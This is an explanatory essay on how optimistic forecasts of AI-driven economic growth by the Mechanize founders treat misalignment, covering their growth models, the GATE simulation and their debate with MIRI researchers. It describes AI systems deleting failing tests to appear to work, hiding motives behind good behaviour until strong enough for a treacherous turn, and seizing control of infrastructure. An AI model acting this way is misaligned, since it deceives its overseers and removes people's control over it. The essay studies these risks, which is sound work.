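# How optimistic forecasts of economy-wide automation treat the risk of misaligned AI

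## The writers and the future they forecast

Economy-wide automation is the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) will do most of the work people now do for pay. Researchers who forecast it often expect the economy to grow many times faster as a result. Much of the recent writing on the subject comes from a small group whose central figures are Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. All three worked at the research institute Epoch AI, and in April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Many other people also expect AI to become that capable, and many of them therefore see it as a threat to human control or even survival. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think such an outcome is unlikely, but many safety researchers dispute their reasons.

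*Alignment* means that an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Developers cannot take this for granted, because they train a modern system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on examples and tests. This process can produce habits or aims that nobody chose, and developers cannot tell from a good score what the system will do in situations the tests left out. Most misalignment is mundane, such as a coding assistant deleting a failing test so that its program appears to work. *Takeover* is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain control over a society's weapons, money, infrastructure and government against the wishes of humans, who then cannot win it back. Besides being misaligned, the systems would have to be capable of seizing control and have some reason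 to prefer that to carrying on with their work.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks for AI models and studies how their abilities grow with the computing power behind them. Erdil, whose interests include mathematics and economics, and Barnett, who has a degree in computer science, were researchers there, and Epoch now lists both as former employees. Their opinions were never the institute's. When Epoch published a podcast in which the two compared their forecasts, it noted in the introduction that dates for human-level AI "differ substantially" within the research team.

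*Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 17 April 2025) described a startup that would make simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI. The three wrote that current models were unreliable, lost track of long tasks and could not carry out long plans without going off course. They said practice in realistic settings would fix this. They measured the potential gain by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, and wanted to achieve full automation as soon as possible.

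In practice, Mechanize began with software engineering. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) described its product in *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年*. An AI agent enters a simulated software project and receives a job, such as building a new feature, deploying an application or finding a bug in unfamiliar code. A program then grades the result, and the AI's developer uses the grade either to measure the agent or to train it. In training, the grade serves as a reward, which makes behaviour that earned a high grade more likely. In May 2026 Mechanize also released a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write a program from scratch that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The natural customers for these products are the companies that build the most advanced models.

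Business Insider, citing four people with knowledge of the matter, reported on 5 August 2026 that one of those companies, Google, was negotiating a deal with Mechanize. *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) put the sum at around $1.5 billion, for a non-exclusive licence to the startup's technology and the right to hire some of its staff. Mechanize had about 35 people at the time (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*) and had raised $9.1 million in April at a valuation of $500 million. Neither company would comment.

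The deal was complete by 12 September, according to a further Business Insider story relayed by another Chinese portal, 新浪网 (2026), in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*. Besiroglu moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August, according to his LinkedIn profile, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly went too. Guive Assadi now runs what remains of Mechanize, which expects to continue with other business. 新浪网 wrote that the company had lost its founding team but named only Besiroglu among the founders who left. It repeated the price figure from the earlier talks.

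The founders have had money at stake in the argument. Their firm sells training material to AI developers, so it does well when those developers press ahead and would do badly if governments called a halt because of the danger of takeover. The belief that takeover is unlikely therefore suits the business, which is worth bearing in mind where the evidence is thin, but is no reason to dismiss what the founders say. Erdil was publicly defending long timelines in November 2023, well before the company existed, and a forecast that full automation is twenty years away does little to attract customers.

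### The forecast

Erdil and Besiroglu gave the fullest spoken account of their outlook in April 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Patel disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize. He asked when they expected a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could step into a computer-based job much as a new employee would. Erdil said around 2045 for an AI that could do literally everything a person can do remotely, which excludes physical work. Besiroglu said he would take five years or 20 per cent off Erdil's timeline, which comes to 2040 or 2041.

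The reasoning behind them rests on a count of the abilities AI has gained. Besiroglu told Patel that over the previous ten years AI had gained a few broad abilities, first playing difficult games, then using language, then abstract reasoning along with coding and perhaps mathematics. That is roughly one every three years. Over the same period, developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude (each order is a factor of ten), so each new ability had required about three orders. Besiroglu saw room for three or four more orders before data centres, power plants and chip factories would take up a sizeable share of world output. At that rate, AI would gain little more than one further ability, and Besiroglu named several that a remote worker might still need, among them coherence over very long tasks, the capacity to act independently,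 and a human-like grasp of images and sound.

Besiroglu also said he would change his mind if an AI could download a newly released video game, with no guides to it in its training data, and play it to the end. He would revise his view considerably if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion, but he thought $100 billion was likely anyway.

How the transition unfolds matters at least as much for safety as when it happens. Besiroglu dislikes the phrase "intelligence explosion" and compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Machines did get more powerful, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, cities grew, and economic growth came from the combination. He expects clever AI, similarly, to be one of many changes happening together.

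Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has popularised the image of "a country of geniuses in a data center". In a conversation with Erdil for Epoch's podcast, Barnett called this image misleading. He expects AIs to do mostly ordinary jobs, such as extracting resources, organising labour, manufacturing and routine maintenance, along with some scientific research. He tentatively suggested that this might be called the standard view at Epoch. Erdil added that mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so an AI that automated all of mathematics would not by itself produce a flood of new technology.

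Erdil also argued that the ordinary skills are the harder ones to automate. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is easy for people is hard for machines. Almost everyone can pick up a cup or assemble a bookcase, and people differ little in how well they do it. To Erdil, such a narrow spread suggests that evolution has already refined the skill, so a machine has a lot to match. People vary far more at chess. Taking computers from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion required about a hundred-thousandfold increase in computing power, counting both hardware and software progress. Erdil takes such a wide gap between humans as a sign that evolution never refined chess ability.

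Once AI has the ordinary skills, the group expects unprecedented growth. Erdil told Patel that growth might accelerate tenfold. The world economy grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, so a tenfold increase would bring it to 30 per cent, a threshold that Epoch's researchers have often used. An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3 per cent and a little over two and a half years at 30 per cent. In their forecast, the economy would still have firms, wages and contracts, and AI workers would join it in large numbers, much as immigrants might.

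*AI 2027*, which appeared in the same month, forecasts a very different future. It is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, and Patel had interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander shortly before he spoke to the Mechanize founders. In the scenario, one leading American company automates programming and then AI research itself during 2027. This sets off a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software fast enough to accelerate progress sharply without more hardware. Within about a year the company's systems far surpass humans at everything. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company ignores signs of misalignment, and the AI bides its time and then kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, builds systems it can understand better and stays in charge. The changes take months rather than the decades Erdil and Besiroglu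 expect, and the decisive events happen in a single laboratory rather than across the whole economy. A misaligned system in *AI 2027* would have few rivals and its makers would have little time to notice anything wrong, whereas in the Mechanize founders' future it would be one worker among a great many, in a world that had been living with AI for years.

### How far the writers agree

The writers disagree about timing. Erdil and Barnett described themselves as roughly the two extremes of opinion at Epoch. Erdil's median date for economic growth above 5 per cent, sustained for a couple of years, was about 35 years away, roughly three times as far off as Barnett's 10 to 15 years. Barnett guessed that Amodei's timeline was shorter than his own by a similar factor.

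Barnett's median was later for growth of 30 per cent, at 20 years or slightly more, partly because he had doubts about the economics. Although he was the most bullish forecaster in the group, he was only 70 or 80 per cent sure that such growth would follow even if an AI were as good as humans at everything and cheap enough to run.

Erdil's timelines have also changed. He recalled that before he looked into AI, he might have put 30 per cent growth two centuries away. In a written debate with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra in November 2023, he estimated that an AI able to do any remote job was 40 years away. By the time of his conversation with Barnett, his estimate was 30 years. He admitted that in the 2023 debate he had underestimated both AI's progress in mathematics and the revenue growth of the leading AI companies. He thought the revenue error was more telling, because he had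 given the companies ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion annually and now believed they would do so by 2028 or 2029. Barnett asked why, if every revision shortened his timeline, he did not shorten it all the way now. Erdil replied that he had not revised it often enough to be sure of a bias.

The figure of 30 years also seems inconsistent with what he told Patel. Thirty years from the spring of 2025 is 2055, but on Patel's podcast he said 2045 for what sounds like the same milestone. These are probably loose numbers from two unscripted conversations, and neither is a good basis for firm conclusions.

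How quickly automation arrives affects safety. If it takes twenty or thirty years, developers, courts and regulators have that long to watch AI systems at work and fix problems. If it takes three or four, they have far less experience to learn from, which weakens any argument that relies on such learning. A reader can accept the founders' picture of broad automation and still worry that it will come too fast.

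The founders make three arguments about the risk of AI takeover. They argue that alignment is tractable by default, meaning that ordinary training and commercial pressure will produce acceptably behaved AI without a separate scientific breakthrough. They expect developers to fix the remaining faults through iterative deployment, in which they release a system, observe how it fails in use and repair the next version. If some AIs still end up with goals of their own, the founders think those AIs would mostly do better by working and trading within the law than by fighting humans for control.

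## What the growth models assume about how AI behaves

The forecast of 30 per cent growth comes from economic models that Erdil, Besiroglu and their colleagues built while they were at Epoch. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against such growth. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) turns similar economics into a simulation that anyone can run online. Barnett helped write the *GATE* paper and choose the parameters. Neither paper was meant as a study of AI safety, but any model of production has to assume something about what the workers do, and in these models most of the workers are eventually AIs.

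### Why AI workers would speed up growth

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard one:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^(1 − α)

Here *Y* is output per year, *L* is the number of workers and *K* is the value of capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. *A* is productivity, which covers technology and anything else that raises output from the same inputs. The exponent α, set at 0.7, measures how strongly output responds to labour.

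Today a society can spend its output on more machines but not on more workers. If *L* stays fixed and *K* doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23 per cent. Raising output by another 23 per cent takes twice as much new capital as the first increase did. Investment alone therefore has diminishing returns, and growth settles at a rate set by technological progress and population growth.

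Now suppose that AI can do any job. *L* then counts people and AI workers together, and a firm can get more AI workers by buying chips and electricity. In economists' terms, labour has become *accumulable*. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, and the extra output pays for the next doubling. How fast this goes depends on *s*, the share of output that the economy invests, and *c*, the cost in dollars of a system that does one person's work. Using American figures for capital, employment and output, Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at a growth rate, before depreciation, of roughly

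*g* = 1,262 × *s* / *c*^0.7

To estimate *c*, they guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, a machine with that much computing power costs about $15,000. An economy that invests a fifth of its output would then grow by 30 per cent a year. They concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if the true number is 10^16. They also leave out the cost of robots. But they expect *c* to fall a long way if capable AI takes another ten or twenty years, because chips keep getting cheaper.

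If AI workers can also do research, they add a second loop, because spending raises *A* as well as *L* and *K*. Doubling every input then more than doubles output, so the growth rate rises. Something similar may have happened before the twentieth century, when extra output fed a larger population, which produced more ideas. Growth accelerates this way when *r* + *d* > 1, where *r* measures how readily research spending turns into productivity and *d* measures how output responds when labour and capital grow together (*d* is 1 if doubling them doubles output). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put *r* at about 0.32 for the American economy, so *d* only has to exceed 0.68.

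Epoch's basic mechanism also appears in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. He shows that once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, output grows at the same rate as the stock of computing power. He finds sustained exponential growth but no runaway acceleration.

Erdil and Besiroglu define *explosive growth* as a year in which gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, is at least 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year. If AI that can do most or all work arrives by the end of the century, they consider explosive growth by then "about as likely as not", which on their scale means a 33 to 66 per cent chance.

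### Alignment as a brake on growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen, including alignment. They argue that a firm that cannot get an AI to do what it wants will not use it on a large scale. If a language model invents references, someone has to check its work. People who worry about AI having too much independence may build systems that leave the important decisions to humans. In all these cases people keep doing some of the economy's tasks, so Erdil and Besiroglu treat misalignment as equivalent to a limit on how much AI can automate.

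How much that limit matters depends on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. A building site short of bricklayers gets little help from extra architects. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, and a low σ means that scarce tasks hold up everything else. Suppose AI makes the automated tasks practically free, a share *u* of tasks stays with people, and all the workers move to those tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

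(1/*u*)^(1/(1 − σ))

With *u* at 10 per cent and σ at one half, output rises a hundredfold. The paper's bad case for alignment has *u* at 25 per cent and σ at one third, both of which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, and output then rises eightfold. That rise has to happen within about eight years to average 30 per cent a year, so a slower rollout would miss the threshold. They conclude that alignment difficulties are "unlikely" to block explosive growth, and they use that word for probabilities of 10 to 33 per cent.

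They give regulation the same rating. They grant that large data centres are easy to find and therefore to police, and that big, visible alignment failures could frighten governments into acting. They weigh this against the technology's enormous value, military rivalry and the falling cost of training a model of any given ability, which would eventually force a government to watch many small developers. They draw a parallel with England, which from the 1780s forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament dropped the restrictions in the 1840s. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation. They still say regulation may well be prudent.

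None of the paper's nine objections is that a catastrophe might cut growth short. Disaster comes up in the definition of explosive growth, which excludes a quick rebound after a crash, and in a discussion of whether people's taste for human-made goods could hold down measured output. Even if it did, according to the paper, a future in which AI poses a serious military risk could be "explosive" in character. That remark treats military danger as a sign of how much AI has changed the world, and doesn't estimate the probability of that danger.

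Erdil and Besiroglu come closest to discussing takeover in a list of open questions, which includes whether early alignment failures will make AI unprofitable to deploy. Many safety researchers expect a misaligned AI to behave well while it is weak and turn on humans once it is strong enough to win, which they call a *treacherous turn*. Businesses would then see nothing wrong, and only cautious developers would pay the extra cost of safety. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the evidence for this is too weak to assume it. If misalignment appears early and costs money, firms will slow down out of self-interest, even without a treaty.

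The 10 to 33 per cent is an estimate of how likely misalignment is to hold back the economy, not of how likely it is to end in disaster. In Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, misalignment slows growth only when somebody notices it and keeps the AI out of a job. A deceptive system that passed every check would be put to work and add to output just as an honest one would. Their forecast would therefore still be correct if AIs seized power after ten years of 30 per cent growth.

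It is also hard to tell how much of Erdil and Besiroglu's overall doubt comes from alignment. They rate five of the nine objections "unlikely" and the other four "very unlikely", meaning 1 to 10 per cent. If the objections were independent and each had the probability at the middle of its range, the chance that nothing blocks explosive growth would be only about one in four. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher figure because they expect the objections to be correlated. For instance, a low σ would strengthen several of them, including the one about alignment.

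### AI workers in Epoch's simulation

*GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics. It links a technology to the economy and back again. Investment buys computing power, computing power produces more capable AI, AI takes over more tasks, and the additional output pays for more investment. Its production function is

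*Y* = *A* × *T*^(1 − α − μ) × *K*^α × *F*^μ

*Y*, *A* and *K* mean the same as before. *F* stands for things that investment cannot increase, such as land. The exponents α and μ set the importance of capital and of *F*, and their default values are 0.35 and 0, so land plays no part unless the user changes the setting. *T* is the combined labour of people and AIs over a whole range of tasks, each with an index *i*:

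*T* = (∫ *T*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ)

*T*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ + *N*ᵢ if AI can do task *i*, and *T*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ if it cannot

*L*ᵢ is the number of people working on a task. *N*ᵢ is the number of "digital workers", which is the computing power devoted to the task divided by the amount needed to match one person. The parameter ρ serves the same purpose as σ above, and its default of −0.65 corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. *A* stays constant, so AI cannot speed up research in general. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI identifies the huge increase in the labour force as the main source of faster growth.

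The assumption about AI's behaviour is that, on any task AI can do, a digital worker is worth exactly as much as a human one, so *L*ᵢ and *N*ᵢ are simply added together. The share of tasks AI can do depends only on *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and it rises smoothly to 100 per cent. An optional setting lets investors doubt that full automation will ever come, but the actual path still always reaches it. The standard runs therefore include nothing like the 2023 paper's bad case, in which misalignment leaves humans doing a quarter of all tasks.

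In *GATE*, an imaginary, benevolent *social planner* decides how to divide output between consumption and investment to maximise a representative household's well-being over time, with less weight on later years. All output that is not reinvested goes to people. *GATE* uses this set-up because it is simple and avoids guesses about how AI markets will work. *GATE* acknowledges that the set-up leaves out strategic behaviour by AI companies and produces no wages or prices.

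In March 2025 Epoch AI, announcing *GATE* (2025), reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent during the period of automation. Three months later Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in the same simulation could already exceed 20 per cent a year with 30 per cent of tasks automated. It passed 30 per cent once AI could do somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent of tasks. They then turned on three settings meant to slow growth, in which developers captured less of the value of their research, investors were unsure how far automation would go, and displaced workers could not change jobs. Growth still reached 12 per cent with 40 per cent of tasks automated and became explosive around full automation.

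The default run had the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. Epoch AI also warns users that the results depend on the assumptions and are not the institute's own forecasts.

*GATE* lets users simulate regulation by capping the size of the largest training runs or taxing hardware. The team hoped to add laws that reserve certain jobs, such as judging, for people. They assign no probability to any of these policies. The limitations section discusses data shortages, market power, retraining and many other topics, but the main text never discusses misalignment, loss of control or catastrophe.

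Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch, pointed out part of this gap. The model has a setting for positive *externalities*, benefits to people other than the investor, because a developer's discoveries also help its rivals. Golub noted that AI research also has negative externalities, including political instability and the possible loss of control of weapons and biological hazards. Investors ignore both kinds, so it is not obvious that they spend too little on AI, and slowing down might be good for society. He asked the team to mention this if they had not already.

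In Potlogea and Ho's simulation, the optimal level of investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centre project. Potlogea and Ho took this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and mentioned only in brackets that one must weigh it against the negative externalities. The caveat deserves more discussion, because the optimal investment is so high only in a model where every year without full automation means lost consumption and automating quickly carries no danger.

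### What has to go right for people to benefit

Output can grow explosively only if AI workers do useful work, and several other conditions must hold for people to be better off as a result. Some of these conditions appear in the papers, while others are inferences from how the models work.

- *AIs do the work they are directed to do.* This is inferred. In *GATE* the planner assigns every digital worker to a task and the task gets done. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss AI that cannot be trusted, but they represent it by keeping AI out of certain jobs. The AI that firms do employ performs as expected.
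- *Someone notices faults and fixes them.* This is also inferred, although Erdil and Besiroglu raise part of it as an open question. Their commercial brake works only if firms can see that a system is unreliable, and automation can resume only after developers have solved the problem.
- *Contracts and property survive.* This is inferred for the Epoch models, in which investment never ends in confiscation. Restrepo states a version of it: he assumes competitive markets in which workers and the owners of computers each receive what their contribution adds to output.
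- *Humans keep a claim on output.* The *GATE* team state this as the planner's goal, but that it would hold in a real economy is an inference. Erdil and Besiroglu leave the matter open. They note that if AIs could own property and buy things, gross world product would reflect the AIs' preferences as well.
- *The transition is gradual.* The *GATE* team state this as a modelling choice, since automation rises smoothly with computing power, though users can make it faster. Erdil defended a slow transition to Patel on the grounds that jobs are more complicated than they look. Booking flights, for example, is only a small part of what a travel agent does.

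Restrepo's model takes property rights for granted, although AIs would eventually be protecting them. He lists policing and national security among the work that growth depends on, and in his model computers eventually take over all such work. Growth models usually leave out coups and revolutions, and nobody faults a forecast for Denmark for doing so, but in Denmark people enforce property rights. Whether AIs would enforce them faithfully is one of the main things safety researchers worry about. Some economists have separate objections to how these models treat property and the possibility that AIs act for themselves.

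Who has a claim on output matters just as much, because the headline figure is gross world product. If AIs became owners and customers, it could grow by 30 per cent a year while human consumption did not grow at all. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that their argument for digital workers is about higher consumption per person only if the AIs' consumption is excluded.

A gradual transition is the hardest of the five to reconcile with explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI takes over the same number of tasks every year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast towards the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones limiting output. The transition also has to be fairly short. A 10,000-fold rise in output averages only 12 per cent a year over 80 years, and has to happen within about 35 years to average 30 per cent. So even if automation proceeds at a steady pace,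 developers would have less time to learn from mistakes when AI took over the most valuable jobs than when it was doing the easier ones.

A software-only intelligence explosion would be faster still. Potlogea and Ho say the simulation cannot represent one as people usually imagine it, with AI improving rapidly while the rest of the economy changes little. The simulation could produce such a jump in software only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 per cent a year.

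### Misbehaviour as a tax

A small model shows what kind of misalignment fits into this type of economics. It is an illustration and comes from neither Epoch work. Let capital *K* and AI labour *N* be the only inputs, let output pay for both, and write

*Y* = *K*^0.4 × (*qN*)^0.6

where *q* is the share of AI work that does what people intended. If *q* is 1, every AI does its job. If *q* is 0.8, a fifth of the work is useless: code that does not run, reports full of invented facts, goods that nobody ordered.

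Suppose the economy invests a fixed share *s* of its output, with 40 per cent of the investment going to capital and 60 per cent to AI labour. If a unit of either costs one unit of output, the growth rate before depreciation is 0.51 × *s* × *q*^0.6. Only *q*^0.6 depends on how the AI behaves. At *q* = 0.8 it equals 0.87, so growth is about 13 per cent lower than at *q* = 1, for example 26 per cent a year instead of 30 per cent.

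Even much worse behaviour would do little damage. If half of all AI work were wasted, growth would still be around 20 per cent. It would fall to today's 3 per cent only if *q* dropped to about 0.02, meaning that 98 per cent of the work was wasted. Misalignment of this kind acts like a tax on AI labour. It makes everyone poorer than they would otherwise be, but the economy keeps growing, and developers can recover the lost growth by raising *q*. On this view, an economist can reasonably regard alignment as a modest problem that firms have every incentive to solve.

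The tax works only for faults that waste effort. Since *q* is a share, it cannot fall below zero, so the formula cannot represent an AI that destroys more than it produces. It also assumes that faults are spread evenly across the economy, which is wrong for copies of a single model because they may all fail in the same way on the same day.

No value of *q* can represent a coordinated seizure of power. AIs planning one might do flawless work for years to earn trust and access, and during that time *q* would be 1 and growth would be excellent. After a takeover, the factories and data centres might run as well as ever, and *Y* might even rise faster, but people would no longer decide what the output was for or receive a share of it. Setting *q* to zero would wrongly show production stopping. It would also allow *q* to recover the following year, although the humans in this scenario cannot fix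 the fault and try again. In *GATE*, a takeover would change the planner and the household, which the model holds fixed, and leave the production function as it was.

For this reason, neither high growth nor a high probability of growth is evidence that AI will stay under control. Someone who thinks takeover is likely can still accept the production function, and may even expect faster growth than Erdil does. An economist could include the danger in a growth model by adding a yearly chance that people permanently lose their consumption, as some do when they weigh growth against the risk of extinction. But the size of that chance would have to come from outside the model, starting with how training shapes AI systems.

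## The case that alignment is tractable by default

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, which teaches it a great deal about what people believe and want. They then train it on examples and ratings of good answers until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Barnett thinks the friendly, obedient assistants this produces are good evidence that alignment will be fairly easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think they are hardly evidence at all. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers were writing about the dangers of advanced AI long before language models existed.

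### Knowing what people want

Much early writing on AI safety described a machine that does exactly what it is told, with terrible results. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie hurls her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional portrayals of AI go. He put the point formally in *The Value Learning Problem*: a superintelligent machine would do what its makers had programmed it to do, which might be a poor match for what they intended. Human wishes come with more unstated conditions than anyone could write down.

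Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had weakened this worry. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said. His claim was about GPT-4's answers as well as its understanding, since an AI could understand human values perfectly and still withhold them or lie. GPT-4's answers about whether an outcome was good or bad were about as reliable as an average person's, and a developer could in principle use them to define another system's goal. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about that goal. He argued that MIRI's researchers had expected difficulty both in specifying human values and in getting an AI to care about them, and that they should be somewhat more hopeful because the first had turned out easier than they expected.

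He had some good evidence about what they used to think. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's level of skill with language before it could match humans at science.

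Yudkowsky replies that he never doubted a superintelligence could work out what people want. He thinks the hard part is getting human values into an AI's preferences, not into its picture of the world. He compares progress on the AI's picture of the world to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but does not fail because of friction in them. He and his colleagues drew this distinction before GPT-4, so they did not invent it afterwards to save their theory. Barnett quotes a MIRI research agenda, which he dates to 2017, in which they wrote that an AI clever enough to work out its intended goals must also be built to pursue them. As an example, they pointed out that people who learn what sex evolved for do not give up contraceptives.

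Bensinger argues that caring is harder to instil than knowledge because the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. A model that reasons badly about chemistry will get its chemistry wrong, and probably its economics too, but a model that is indifferent to human welfare can do well at both. The obvious reply is that developers can penalise bad conduct as easily as bad chemistry. If half the training examples test how the model treats people, indifference will lower its score. But the penalty applies only to conduct, so a model that wanted something else, and had worked out that good behaviour would help it get there, would score just as well as one that cared about people.

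A more technical reply to Barnett concerns simplicity. Training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well. Suppose that a goal which takes *k* bits to describe, given everything the model already knows, has a weight of 2^−*k*. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that real concern for people takes 100 bits and some other goal that produces the same behaviour in training takes 90. The odds are then 2^10, or about a thousand to one, in favour of the wrong goal. A better-informed model can describe both goals more briefly, but if each description shrinks by 50 bits, the odds stay the same. On this argument, GPT-4's grasp of human values is reassuring only if it makes the right goal easier to describe *relative to* the wrong ones. It may do so, because "do what the user wants" could be the shortest description of all for a model that has read so much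 human writing and then spent its later training serving users. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real system.

About a year later, Barnett regretted the wording of his post and restated its main idea. He wrote that around 2015, many people expected developers to give a general AI a fixed goal, which it would pursue rigidly to its logical extreme. The evidence supports his point that current language models do not behave like that, so the broom and the genie are poor guides to present systems. It does not show whether a model that follows instructions sensibly would keep doing so if it had a real alternative.

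### Good behaviour as evidence of good motives

Barnett went further on 25 April 2024, writing in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on an effective altruism discussion site, that alignment would "probably be somewhat easy". He had spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4 and found it "substantially more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans". He also found that it reasoned well about strange thought experiments that were almost certainly not in its training data, so he thought it had done more than memorise approved answers. He granted that GPT-4 might be hiding quite different desires, or might understand morality without caring about it, but he found it more plausible that its good conduct had generalised, as it does in people.

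Yudkowsky and Soares published the fullest version of their case in 2025, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. The book's thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their argument about goals appears in the supplement, under the heading *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They ask the reader to compare an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one whose tangle of odd drives makes it helpful under ordinary conditions, but which would like some other state of affairs even better. Both are pleasant to deal with on a normal day.

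Yudkowsky and Soares model the second AI on the human species. Evolution in effect trained people to pass on their genes, and prehistoric people did this well. But the drives they acquired led to children only under the old conditions, so their descendants invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to depart from their training in a similar way. They add that a model's friendly words reveal little about its inner workings, because its developers trained it "over and over and over" until it produced them. In their view, a model that plays a grizzled sea captain does not become one. They write that many different goals could make an AI enjoy playing a nice character, and that most of these goals would end badly for humans if a very powerful AI pursued them fully.

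In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compare suspecting AI of hidden malice to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone. Most of the possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous, they argue, but nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously without some specific reason to suspect the colleague. They think the same reasoning applies to AI, because millions of people use it every day in situations its training never covered, often after giving it new tools and powers, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

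Probability theory shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. By Bayes' rule,

odds of hidden motives after watching = odds before × (chance of good behaviour if there are hidden motives) / (chance of good behaviour if there are none)

If an AI with hidden motives and an honest AI would both behave well 99 times in 100, the likelihood ratio is 1, and watching an AI's behaviour gives no evidence of which kind it is. Someone who began by putting the chance of hidden motives at 1 per cent, or at 90 per cent, would have no reason to change that estimate. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned AI*, a sympathetic response to the founders' essay, similarly observes that much of a person's estimate comes from their prior beliefs and from whether they give more weight to theory or to experience.

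The cookie story works because people have excellent priors about colleagues. They have known many, have seen them off guard, and know how rare poisoners are. They have no comparable record for AIs more capable than themselves, and those AIs, unlike colleagues, are made by rewarding the appearance of generosity. The opposing prior, that most possible goals behind friendly role-play are dangerous, is no better founded. It treats goals as if training picked one at random, but training heavily favours some kinds of goal over others, and the two sides disagree about which kinds.

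*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, names two reasons why observation might mislead after Lance Armstrong and King Lear. Armstrong looked like an unusually clean cyclist because he had a sophisticated operation for hiding his drug use. Lear's daughters treated him well until he gave them his kingdom. Barnett's conversations with GPT-4 could not settle either problem, because he could see only its answers and it had no power to gain by behaving badly. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s line-by-line reply to the founders, likewise points out that no known model could take over or survive without humans, so a model with bad intentions would gain nothing by acting on them yet.

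### Using each model to align the next

Barnett acknowledged in 2024 that GPT-4's good behaviour did not by itself show that smarter AIs would be easy to align. His case for smarter AIs relied on the idea that judging work is usually easier than producing it. For example, checking a completed crossword takes far less skill than solving it. He argued that people should therefore be able to tell whether an AI slightly smarter than themselves is behaving badly, and reward or penalise it accordingly. Once aligned, that AI could help them judge a slightly smarter one. He saw no physically realistic level of intelligence at which this process would have to fail.

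The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that if the argument were sound, one could use GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to supervise GPT-4 through a series of models of intermediate size. Researchers had tried something similar in an experiment on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a stronger model learns from the judgements of a weaker one. By Greenblatt's account, adding intermediate models helped on chess puzzles and, he believed, on nothing else the researchers tried. It did not help with scoring a chatbot's answers, the task closest to what Barnett had in mind.

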